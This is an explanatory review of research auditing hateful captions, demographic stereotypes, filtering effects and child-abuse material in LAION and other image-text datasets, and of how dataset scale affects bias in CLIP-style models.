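LAION supplied a detector score for each image, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and recommended a cut-off of 0.5 for users who wanted to remove explicit pictures. The detector ignores the caption. In the LAION-2B-en sample, Birhane and colleagues found that this score had a correlation of only 0.227 with the caption's hate score and 0.076 with its aggression score. A linear fit on the image score would therefore explain only about 5% of the variation in the hate score.

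Of the images above the cut-off for unsafe content, 6.25% had captions that scored over 0.5 for hate, 26 times the rate of 0.24% among the rest. But so few images are above the cut-off that removing them all would leave roughly two thirds of the hateful captions, or about 5.5 million in the full dataset. Some of these captions describe sexual violence against women but accompany inoffensive pictures.

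Even this imperfect filter would lower the Hate Content Rate from 0.344% to 0.24%, a drop more than twice as large as the increase between the two datasets. The filter would presumably lower the rate for LAION-400M too, but the choice of filter seems to affect the rate more than a 5.6-fold difference in dataset size does.

Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and text together. They also want dataset builders to publish the raw scores instead of fixed tags, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories can choose a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photos.

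### Which people appear with which words

A hate classifier can't detect a stereotype when the captions are inoffensive. "Police arrest suspect" contains no slur, but if the men in pictures with such captions disproportionately look Middle Eastern, a model can learn the association. To look for patterns like this, an auditor needs labels describing the people in the pictures, which LAION-400M doesn't have.

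To label people's perceived gender and race or ethnicity, Girrbach and colleagues first used an object detector to draw boxes around 277 million people. They dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million people in 108 million images. Three AI models that can interpret images then labelled perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes and perceived race or ethnicity in a sample of 7 million. Girrbach and colleagues kept almost only the boxes on which all three models agreed, and trained two smaller classifiers on a selection of them. These classifiers labelled everyone else.

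The classifiers were right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race on boxes held back from training. But the labels counted as correct came from the same three models, so the comparison with people is more informative. Two people labelled 648 of the images. They agreed with the race classifier at 0.638 and with each other at 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about what race someone appears to be.

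About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in 28%, four times as many as the next largest racial group, and race was unclear in more than half. Girrbach and colleagues then took all the images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Share of crime-related images, relative to share of the dataset |
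|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |
| Men (all groups) | +57% |

People who look Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the dataset overall. Among captions that were not neutral, 40% of those for people who look Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

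When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured could be a police officer, a victim or a lawyer rather than a criminal. Some of the figure for Middle Eastern people probably comes from news reports about wars and terrorism. The contrastive loss still rewards a model for matching the words to the face in all these cases.

These associations may or may not grow with scale. Girrbach and colleagues annotated only LAION-400M, so there is no equivalent table for LAION-2B-en.

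### Whom the filters remove

Filtering also changes the mix of people in the data. In a sample of 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool, Hong and colleagues measured the pass rate for different groups, which is the share of a group's pairs that the CLIP filter keeps. The overall rate was 30%. Rates were lower for LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries. English captions passed 48% of the time, well above the rate for any other language.

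Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering, there were 42% more male faces than female ones, and afterwards 64% more. They call this widening of an existing gap "exclusion amplification". Girls and young women passed the filter more often than boys and young men, but older women passed less often than older men.

The pattern was different for race. When faces were grouped by their CLIP representations, those in the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by those in the Latino, White and Asian groups. White faces were by far the most common, so the filter did not simply favour the majority in this case.

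The CLIP filter used to build LAION-400M can favour a stereotype over an accurate caption. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, only the housewife caption would have passed the filter. Birhane and colleagues chose this example to make a point, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

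The pass rates are also only correlational evidence. Some groups may appear more often on websites with well-written alt-text, which would raise their pass rates under any filter that checks whether text and image match. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. When they looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared.

Different filters can favour different groups of people. LAION also built a model that predicts how attractive an image is, and Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on a subset selected with that model. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that images with "woman" or "women" in the caption were more likely than average to score highly, while those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely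 to. Among roughly 625,000 images in the top-rated subset, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 used "gay" and none used "non-binary". Being kept by a filter does not always benefit a group, and Taylor and colleagues link the higher scores for women to the male gaze in Western art.

Gadre and colleagues discarded every pair whose image or text their detectors flagged as unsafe, but Hong and colleagues still found that about 1% of a sample of 400,000 pairs came from websites classed as pornographic, extremist or violent. At that rate, the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain about 130 million from such sites, of which 33 million would also pass the CLIP filter. Many of them may be harmless, since only 211 of the 4,104 pairs from these sites in the sample had sexually explicit text. The CLIP filter removed all but 11 of those 211, although it wasn't designed to remove explicit material.

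### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

Child abuse images in a dataset matter however small their share. Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for them in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He mainly used PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the picture. He also searched for images similar to the matches and sent new candidates to outside organisations to check. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined about 32 million entries, confirmed 1,008 abuse images and called this "a significant undercount".

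LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. It noted that they contained links to images, not the images themselves. This made the problem harder to fix, because people who had already downloaded the images had their own copies, which no central host could delete.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. The first of Re-LAION-5B's two versions drops pairs with both a very high unsafe-image score and suspicious keywords, about 1.1% of the original. The second, stricter version drops about 3%, including most pornography. Dataset builders now use the stricter version as a filter. For example, *MONET*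 (2026), which describes a training set for image generators, accepts pairs from LAION-2B-en only if they are also in Re-LAION.

LAION argues that 2,236 is an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and that it refutes claims of many thousands of abuse images. But it is a limit only on images that the organisations or Stanford already knew about, so the true number is unknown. The fingerprints LAION used also match only identical files, whereas PhotoDNA can recognise a resized picture. LAION would therefore have missed altered copies unless Thiel had already found them.

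LAION's detector had given nearly all the matches a score above 0.99. If LAION had removed the highest-scoring images in 2022 instead of tagging them, hardly any of these links would have been in the dataset. The 2,236 links made up 0.00004% of the dataset, far too few to affect any rate.

### From data to model behaviour

Stereotypes and hateful captions, unlike the abuse images, are a concern mostly because of how they affect a model's behavior. The best evidence on this effect comes from the person-level labels, which Girrbach and colleagues used to predict gender bias in both Stable Diffusion and CLIP. They generated 100 images for each of 3,710 social categories with two versions of Stable Diffusion and counted how many showed women. The training data explained 64% and 63% of the variation between categories, about as much as for CLIP. Allowing for a curved relationship added only one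 to three percentage points.

An auditor can therefore use a dataset to predict fairly well which words a model will associate with women and which with men. The share of variation explained doesn't show how strong those associations will be, because it would stay the same if a model doubled every bias in its data. The prediction also doesn't cover race, or which label from a list a model will give a face.

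The Hate Content Rate is an even less direct measure of model behaviour. It doesn't record who is in the picture or which group the caption insults. Many of the flagged captions are pornographic, and it isn't obvious how one more flagged caption in every 2,200 would make a model more likely to label a Black man a criminal. Only tests on models trained on the two datasets could detect such an effect.

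## Audits of released models trained on 400 million and 2 billion pairs

Comparing two datasets properly means training the same model on each, which is far too expensive for most outside researchers. OpenCLIP, an open-source project that retrains CLIP on public data, has released a few model designs in two versions, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en. Instead of training models, an auditor can download both versions, run them on the same photographs and compare the labels.

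In design names like ViT-L/14, ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of image encoder that cuts a picture into square patches before processing it. The next letter gives the model's size (B for base, L for large), and the number is the width of each patch in pixels. ViT-L/14 has 428 million parameters, the values that training adjusts, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about 150 million each. ViT-B/32 needs about a third as much computation per picture as ViT-B/16 because its patches are larger.

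### The Chicago portraits

After their audit of hateful captions, Birhane and colleagues tested both versions of ViT-L/14, the largest design that OpenCLIP offered in a matching pair, and OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design. For test pictures they used the Chicago Face Database, which has portraits of 307 women and 290 men. Of these 597 people, 197 are Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. The people pictured consented to this use, received payment, and chose their own race and gender from a short list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression against a plain white background, so clothing and lighting can't explain a difference between groups.

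The test has five steps:

1. Software shrinks and crops each portrait to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The auditors write eight labels as sentences of the form "A photo of a criminal". The labels are "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The last seven come from OpenAI's bias check. "Human being" is new, and it takes the place of OpenAI's labels for race and gender.
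3. The model turns every portrait and every sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length one.
4. The auditors calculate the cosine similarity of each portrait with each sentence, multiply it by 100 and apply the softmax function, which gives eight probabilities per portrait.
5. The label with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

| Training data of ViT-L/14 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | All faces labelled "human being" (%) | Black men labelled "criminal" (%) | Black women labelled "criminal" (%) |
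|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |
| LAION-400M | 73.9 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION-2B-en | 75.4 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

With the larger LAION dataset, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points while the share of faces labelled "human being" halved. The number of Black men labelled "criminal" went from 13 of the 93 to 72, which is far too big a jump to come from the particular men in the database. (The accuracy gain may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, since the *OpenCLIP* project page lists 72.8% and 75.3% for the two LAION models.)

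Counting only the top label makes the change look more abrupt than it is. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65, so it roughly tripled, while the count went up more than fivefold. In terms of the raw scores the shift is small:

$$\frac{1}{100}\left[\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}-\ln\frac{0.22}{0.78}\right]\approx 0.019$$

An increase of about 0.02 in the cosine similarity for "criminal", relative to the other labels, would be roughly enough to produce the new average. Even so, software that acts on the top label would treat most of these men differently.

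Each of the three models gave more than 80% of the portraits a label other than "human being". The phrase itself is probably part of the reason, because few people caption a photograph "human being" and a contrastive model's scores depend on how often a text and a picture occur together.

### Where the "criminal" labels came from

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the audit to more models and published the change in every label for every group. For ViT-L/14 the changes look like this:

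| Group (portraits) | "Human being" (points) | "Criminal" (points) | "Suspicious person" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men (93) | +1 | +63 | −65 |
| Black women (104) | −15 | +20 | −5 |
| Latino men (52) | +6 | +69 | −75 |
| Latina women (56) | −41 | +36 | +5 |
| White men (93) | −2 | +54 | −52 |
| White women (90) | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian men (52) | +50 | +29 | −79 |
| Asian women (57) | +11 | +7 | −18 |

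After scaling, Black men received 59 more "criminal" labels and 60 fewer "suspicious person" labels. Their "human being" labels rose by one, so their top labels don't show the shift in probability from "human being" to "criminal" that Birhane and colleagues described in 2023, especially for Black faces. Tests like OpenAI's and DataComp's count "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" together as crime-related labels. By that count, the rate for Black men fell by one point, and the largest increase was 56 points, for White women.

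The drop in "human being" labels, from 111 portraits to 56, was also uneven across groups. The label went to about 50 fewer portraits of White women, 23 fewer of Latina women and 16 fewer of Black women, but to 26 more of Asian men.

A swap from one insulting label to another, here from "suspicious person" to "criminal", can still be a change for the worse, because "criminal" means guilt and "suspicious person" only suggests it. Birhane and colleagues place the result in a long American history of portraying Black men as criminals. They cite research on wrongful convictions, which found that innocent Black people are seven and a half times more likely than White people to be convicted of murder. But because both labels are insulting, the result depends heavily on how the auditor groups them.

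A smaller test in the 2023 paper is weak evidence for any conclusion. Birhane and colleagues replaced the eight labels with combinations of race and gender, such as "Asian woman", and found that the model trained on more data mistook more Latino people for Asian. The number rose from 7 to 10 of the 56 Latina women and from 4 to 6 of the 52 Latino men, a total increase of five people. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs, made this mistake with 23 of the Latina women.

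### The smaller models moved the other way

The 2024 audit covers 14 checkpoints, but that number overstates how many comparisons it contains. They belong to five designs, two of which have no version trained on LAION-2B-en, and several pairs are copies of the same model saved one pass through the data apart. Only three designs allow a comparison of dataset sizes. This is how often each labelled a face "criminal", first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B-en:

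| Group | ViT-L/14 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4 → 77.4 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 99.5 → 79.6 |
| Latino men | 1.9 → 71.2 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 98.1 → 51.0 |
| White men | 8.1 → 61.3 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 89.3 → 33.3 |
| Asian men | 0 → 28.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 88.9 → 9.6 |
| Black women | 21.2 → 41.4 | 43.8 → 32.7 | 81.5 → 8.2 |
| Latina women | 3.6 → 39.3 | 20.5 → 14.3 | 16.1 → 0.9 |
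| White women | 2.2 → 23.3 | 12.8 → 21.1 | 9.4 → 0.6 |
| Asian women | 0 → 7.0 | 7.5 → 1.8 | 10.5 → 0 |
| All 597 faces | 7.7 → 45.4 | 46.8 → 26.5 | 63.8 → 24.5 |

(The bottom row weights each group by its number of portraits. Black men start at 12.4% here and at 14.0% in the 2023 paper because the newer figure appears to average two checkpoints.)

With the larger dataset, the "criminal" rate rose for every group in ViT-L/14. It fell for every group in the two smaller designs, except for White women in ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy also rose from 62.9% to 66.6%, according to the *OpenCLIP* page, so more data improved both scores for this design. Birhane and colleagues report in the abstract that the "criminal" rate in the smaller models fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men, but these figures are percentage points and apply only to ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/16, the rate fell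 by about 40 points for Black men and 46 for Latino men.

The choice of design mattered even more than the dataset. With LAION-400M as the training data, ViT-L/14 labelled 12% of the Black men "criminal" and ViT-B/32 labelled 99%, a larger difference than any change of dataset in the table produced. Switching to one of the smaller designs also reversed the result of Birhane and colleagues, as they had warned in 2023 that it might.

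ViT-L/14 arguably deserves more weight because it is the most accurate of the three, and developers who train on billions of pairs usually want a large model. If harmful associations grow with data only once a model is big enough to learn them in detail, the small models' results would be misleading. This hypothesis is reasonable, but results from a single large architecture can't confirm it. It also doesn't explain why the results for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which have almost the same number of parameters, differed so much at 400 million pairs.

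The figures for the smaller designs have a further problem, because part of the "before" figure for ViT-B/16 seems to come from a different design. When trained on LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 reportedly labelled 84.13% of the 52 Latino men "criminal", which is 43.75 men. That fraction must be an average over four checkpoints, but OpenCLIP had only two ViT-B/16 checkpoints trained on that dataset. The other two are presumably from ViT-B/16+, a variant that takes larger images, needs about 50% more computation and has no LAION-2B-en version.

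The chart of changes in each label seems to compare single checkpoints. In that chart, the "criminal" rate for Black women in ViT-B/16 rose by 9.6 points instead of falling by 11, while the rate for Black men fell by 31 points instead of 40. The smaller models still show the overall reversal, but the direction of change is unclear for some groups of women.

### Contradictions over the non-human labels

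The 2024 paper is inconsistent about animal and ape labels. In the abstract, Birhane and colleagues write that these labels became less common as the training data grew. In the results, they write that the scores for the four non-human labels were close to zero in every model, whatever the dataset. They also write that the models labelled people with these non-human classes instead of "human being". A label with a score near zero can't be the top label for most faces, so the last statement must be wrong.

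The paper's chart of changes shows that non-human labels declined by one face in each of three groups, all in ViT-B/32, and didn't change anywhere else. The decrease reported in the abstract is therefore real but amounts to three portraits. When the models didn't label a face "human being", they almost always labeled it "criminal" or "suspicious person".

The statements about "human being" conflict too. One passage says the label became more common for all races and genders as the data grew, but a later one says it became less common in ViT-L/14. The chart matches the later passage for four of the eight groups. The discussion then concludes that larger datasets make racial dehumanisation worse, but it bases this on ViT-L/14 and leaves out the two designs in which the "criminal" rate fell.

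The style of the portraits may contribute to the "criminal" label. They show unsmiling people facing the camera against a blank wall, much like police booking photographs, which have captions that mention arrests and crimes. A model that responds to this style would label people of every race as criminals, which would help explain why ViT-L/14 did so for 61% of the White men. Style can't explain the gap between Black and White men, because they all posed in the same way. Birhane and colleagues also report, from preliminary checks, that the "criminal" label was strongly correlated with measurements such as the ratio of face width to height. They warn that such a model revives physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

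### Disparity and harm rate in other pictures

Al Sahili and colleagues audited OpenCLIP with two other sets of pictures and with separate scores for inequality and for frequency. Their measure of inequality is Max Skew. If a model gives some label to a share $p_A$ of one group and $p_B$ of another, then

$$S_{A,B} = \max\left(\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_A}\right)$$

In Al Sahili and colleagues' example, the rates are 12% and 8%. The two fractions are 0.04/0.08 = 0.50 and 0.04/0.12 = 0.33, so Max Skew is the larger of the two, 0.50. It is zero when the rates are equal. For race, they average Max Skew over every pair of groups. They also report the harm rate.

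Applied to Black and White men in the Chicago portraits, Max Skew gives a surprising result:

| Design | "Criminal" rate with LAION-400M, Black / White men (%) | Max Skew | "Criminal" rate with LAION-2B-en, Black / White men (%) | Max Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 12.4 / 8.1 | 0.53 | 77.4 / 61.3 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.0 / 62.6 | 0.42 | 49.5 / 26.9 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | 99.5 / 89.3 | 0.11 | 79.6 / 33.3 | 1.39 |

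In all three designs, the frequency of the label and its inequality moved in opposite directions. With more data, ViT-L/14 labelled far more men "criminal" but did so more evenly. The smaller designs used the label less, and White men benefited more than Black men. Ratios between groups tend to swing widely when rates are low, but in ViT-B/32 the gap in percentage points also widened, from 10 to 46. The smaller models therefore improved with scale only in their harm rate.

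Al Sahili and colleagues took 10,954 pictures from FairFace, about 780 for each gender in each of seven racial groups. FairFace pictures show only faces, so they added PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. They tested for crime-related labels and for adjectives on two scales psychologists use to describe stereotypes: communion (roughly, warmth towards others) and agency (roughly, drive and competence). For the adjectives, the model matched each picture with phrases of the form "photo of a friendly person".

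The results for crime labels, again with LAION-400M first and LAION-2B-en second:

| Design and pictures | Race skew | Gender skew | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 2.18 → 2.65 | 3 → 3 |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 3.10 → 1.24 | 8 → 7 |
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 0.45 → 1.07 | 6 → 5 |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 1.86 → 1.98 | 8 → 7 |

These figures come from the paper's table of raw results. A separate table of differences repeats OpenAI's CLIP figures in rows labelled OpenCLIP, so the raw scores are safer to use.

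For ViT-L/14, race skew on crime labels rose clearly in both FairFace and PATA. A skew of 4.02 means that for an average pair of racial groups, one gets the label about five times as often as the other. Gender skew rose in FairFace and fell by more than half in PATA. The share of people given a crime label stayed at 3% in FairFace and dropped slightly in PATA, so the larger dataset changed who got the label much more than how many people got it.

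When LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, 14 of the 24 skew scores in Al Sahili and colleagues' results rose and 10 fell, close to the even split expected by chance. The scores cover two designs, two sets of pictures, race and gender, and three kinds of label. They don't support the abstract's statement that the larger dataset "further increases OpenCLIP bias", or the discussion's stronger claim that every measured bias metric got worse. The narrower claim that race skew on crime labels rose is better supported, as it holds in three of four cases.

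They also write that ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en, the most accurate OpenCLIP model in their study, had the highest rate of crime labels. But its rate on FairFace was 3%, tied for the lowest. The highest was 13%, for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

With the larger dataset, the share of FairFace faces to which ViT-B/32 gave an adjective for low communion rose from 16% to 42%, one of the largest changes in the study. Race skew alone would not have revealed this increase, because it fell from 0.37 to 0.22 as the model spread these adjectives more evenly across races. For ViT-L/14, the share fell slightly, from 20% to 17%.

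On the Chicago portraits, ViT-L/14 with LAION-2B-en labelled 45% of faces "criminal", compared with 3% for crime labels in FairFace. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests offered different lists of labels. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a choice between crime-related and non-human words, but these two together make up less than a tenth of their OpenCLIP results, so the models must have had other, probably more ordinary, labels to choose from.

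### Debiasing and data source

The same paper tests three methods for reducing bias without retraining the model. One of them, Bias Prompts, removes the directions that correspond to gender or race from the text vectors. On ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en, it cut gender skew on crime labels in FairFace from 2.65 to 0.79. But race skew rose from 4.02 to 6.84 and the share of faces with a crime label rose from 3% to 13.6%, which a developer who looked only at gender skew would have missed.

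Al Sahili and colleagues also compared LAION with OpenAI's private data, both at 400 million pairs. For ViT-L/14 on FairFace, OpenAI's model had much lower gender skew on crime labels than LAION's (0.23 against 2.18) but much higher race skew (5.28 against 2.76). The abstract wrongly describes LAION as improving gender fairness and increasing racial skew. In three of four comparisons, changing the data source affected ViT-L/14's crime skew more than enlarging LAION did. The exception was race skew in PATA. This gives some support to the paper's title, *Data Matters Most*, although the two teams' training runs also differed in other ways.

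### What else changed between the models

OpenCLIP's matching pairs share a design, but they did not go through the same training. For ViT-L/14, the training details are in an appendix to the 2023 audit by Birhane and colleagues and in LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*:

| | LAION-400M version | LAION-2B-en version |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | About 13 billion | 32 billion |
| Average passes over each pair | 32 | About 14 |
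| Batch size | 38,400 | 79,000, later 86,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Similarity threshold of the dataset | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The model with the larger dataset also processed about two and a half times as many samples during training. Some of its "criminal" labels could therefore come from longer training rather than the larger dataset, since longer training might strengthen associations in the data.

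Batch size changes the training task, because doubling the batch doubles the number of wrong captions the model must distinguish from the right one for each image. A photograph of a man in a grey T-shirt will then have more captions that nearly fit it, and the model must use finer differences to choose between them. Nobody has shown whether this makes a model rely more or less on race.

The lower similarity threshold may have contributed to the higher rate of hateful captions, and it also complicates every comparison between models trained on the two LAION datasets, including the comparisons by Al Sahili and colleagues.

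LAION also reports that the loss spiked and training failed at the 75th of 160 stages of the larger-data run. After trying other random orderings of the data, different learning rates and changes to the architecture, the team went back to stage 69 and continued with more precise arithmetic. The final model comes from this one repaired run. Auditors have no second run on the same data to compare it with, so they can't tell how much the "criminal" rate would vary by chance. A shift of 0.02 in cosine similarity is small enough to make chance variation a serious concern. The large number of portraits reduces uncertainty about this model, but not about other models trained on the same dataset.

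Birhane and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, and say that batch size and the number of passes through the data probably influenced their results. Yet they also write that the harm "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling", which a comparison of these checkpoints cannot establish.

Al Sahili and colleagues also planned to compare all eight combinations of two model sizes, two dataset sizes and two data sources, but no public model was trained on 2 billion pairs from OpenAI's private data. They write that a fivefold increase in data left CLIP's skew almost unchanged, but OpenAI's models in the study all trained on 400 million pairs, so there was no such increase. Unlike LAION, OpenAI limited the number of pairs for each search query, so enlarging its dataset might have a different effect. The audits can therefore compare two particular LAION datasets, but they can't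 distinguish a general effect of scale from an effect of how LAION collects data.

The effect of longer training could be tested with existing models. For their scaling-law study, Cherti and colleagues trained models on LAION-2B-en for 13 billion samples, the same length as the LAION-400M run. Running the 597 Chicago portraits through one of these models would take minutes. If it labelled about as many Black men "criminal" as the model trained for 32 billion samples did, longer training would be an unlikely cause of the difference between the audited models. The comparison would still be imperfect, because training for the same number of samples repeats each pair fewer times when the dataset is larger.

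## Experiments that train models on controlled data

The released OpenCLIP models differ in training length, batch size and similarity threshold as well as in data. A researcher who trains models from scratch can keep the other factors the same and change only the data. This is expensive. A single run in one of these experiments used 256 of Google's chips for 3.3 days. Most of the work comes from Google DeepMind, which uses a private web dataset called WebLI.

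### Household objects and where they come from

These experiments rely on two sets of photographs to measure how well a model works outside the West. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes both. Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of 289 kinds of item from homes in 63 countries, each tagged with the household's monthly income. Researchers test models on the 21,536 photographs whose topics match an ImageNet class. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which its makers crowdsourced from six world regions and checked by hand.

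The obvious test is to have a model name the object. Pouget and colleagues also introduced a geo-localisation test. They fit a linear classifier to the image encoder's vectors for 5, 10 or 25 photographs per country, then use it to predict where other photographs come from. If the predictions are good, the encoder has learned what distinguishes one place from another.

Geo-localisation is debatable as a harm metric. A woman in Nairobi benefits if her phone recognises her stove, but identifying the stove's location as Kenya helps her less and may reduce her privacy.

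### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments. The researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before, and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion from them. They removed harmful images and personal information, but did not filter by language or by how well the image and text matched.

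They trained SigLIP models, a variant of CLIP whose loss treats each image-text pair as a separate classification, either match or mismatch. They trained every model on 100 billion samples, which took 100 passes through the smallest dataset, ten through the middle one and one through the largest.

Random sampling gives the three datasets the same average quality and the same mix of languages and people, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en. Random sampling also leaves out any drop in quality that comes with collecting more pairs.

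These are the error rates, in per cent, with 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs:

| Test | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 41.2 → 39.4 → 39.0 | 31.2 → 29.7 → 28.5 | 29.6 → 25.6 → 24.9 |
| MS-COCO, right caption first | 56.5 → 51.6 → 53.4 | 49.7 → 47.2 → 45.3 | 48.6 → 42.0 → 42.5 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 52.0 → 51.9 → 51.6 | 50.2 → 48.1 → 49.0 | 50.0 → 48.6 → 47.4 |
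| GeoDE, naming the object | 7.8 → 8.3 → 8.7 | 6.0 → 5.9 → 4.9 | 6.0 → 4.9 → 4.8 |
| Landmarks, naming the place | 65.0 → 61.0 → 59.4 | 50.4 → 46.4 → 45.7 | 48.1 → 40.1 → 38.8 |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 77.7 → 75.8 → 72.1 | 63.6 → 64.1 → 58.3 | 64.6 → 59.1 → 53.7 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 72.8 → 71.5 → 71.4 | 61.9 → 62.3 → 57.8 | 56.9 → 50.2 → 47.6 |
| GeoDE, guessing the region | 61.1 → 60.8 → 59.2 | 54.2 → 53.6 → 48.3 | 54.6 → 47.6 → 44.7 |
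| Retrieval in seven scarce languages | 91.2 → 84.3 → 83.2 | 87.7 → 77.1 → 75.0 | 86.6 → 73.7 → 70.9 |
| Retrieval in other languages | 63.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 55.5 → 46.8 → 45.4 | 53.4 → 43.1 → 41.8 |

Scores on the usual tests nearly levelled off after 10 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues call these tests Western-centric, but the label is loose because the group includes a test on slides of colon tissue. ViT-H's average error on the 15 Western-centric tests was 24.5% with both 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, while its average error on the six tests of cultural diversity fell from 41.8% to 39.5%. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.9 for the change on the Western-centric tests and 0.002 for the change on the cultural diversity tests.

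Summed over the three model sizes, geo-localisation accounts for 87% of that cultural gain from 10 to 100 billion pairs. The average error on the three naming tests fell by only 0.5 points for ViT-B, 0.2 for ViT-L and 0.9 for ViT-H, and ViT-L got slightly worse at naming household objects.

Changes this small could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, and their p-values measure how consistent the gains were across tests, not whether a second run would reproduce them. Pouget and colleagues, who also used the ViT-B/16 size, trained each model three times and found 95% margins of error of about half a point on Dollar Street and up to 1.3 points on landmarks. For guessing the country in Dollar Street, the margin was also about half a point, but Wang and colleagues' three models improved by 3.7 to 5.8 points. So the gain in geo-localisation is probably real, but there is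 little evidence that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made the models better at recognising poor people's belongings.

The results for languages are clearer. Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages. Seven of these languages, including Bengali, Hebrew and Swahili, together make up 0.8% of the training data. As the training data grew, retrieval improved more in these seven than in the other languages at every model size. For Telugu, which makes up 0.036% of the data, ViT-H's error rate in finding the right caption fell from 96.4% to 73.1% and then to 65.3%.

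Training on 100 billion pairs did not help with Maori, which makes up about 0.001% of the data, or what would be roughly a million pairs in the full dataset. ViT-H failed to find the right Maori caption for 99.3% of images with the smallest dataset and 99.2% with the largest.

Wang and colleagues also raised each of the seven languages to 1% of the training samples. With 1 billion pairs, this reduced ViT-L's error on Bengali captions from 90.8% to 76.0%. Training on 10 billion pairs without rebalancing reduced it to 66.4%. Rebalancing made the model train on the same Bengali pairs about nine times as often. The larger dataset kept the amount of Bengali in training the same but used about ten times as many different pairs, which evidently helped more.

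### Gender associations and gaps between groups

The same models did not become less stereotyped. Wang and colleagues measured what they call representation bias by matching ImageNet photographs, few of which show people, with the labels "Male" and "Female". An even-handed model would pick each label about half the time. (Captions about birds and plug connectors also use "male", so part of any lean may have nothing to do with men.)

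They then tested gender associations on FairFace. For each face, the model chose between a stereotypically female job and another position: nurse or doctor, secretary or manager, librarian or scientist, receptionist or executive, housekeeper or homeowner. The gap for each pair is the probability of the stereotypically female job for women minus its probability for men. The table shows the average of the five gaps, along with the differences in accuracy between groups.

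| Measure, with 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs labelled "Male" (%) | 83.2 → 84.5 → 85.2 | 88.2 → 86.4 → 85.5 | 86.8 → 85.0 → 86.6 |
| Average occupation gap between women and men (points) | 36 → 41 → 49 | 18 → 41 → 42 | 25 → 49 → 41 |
| Dollar Street, richest minus poorest homes (points) | 32.5 → 29.9 → 29.0 | 29.7 → 29.8 → 30.4 | 32.2 → 33.0 → 32.1 |
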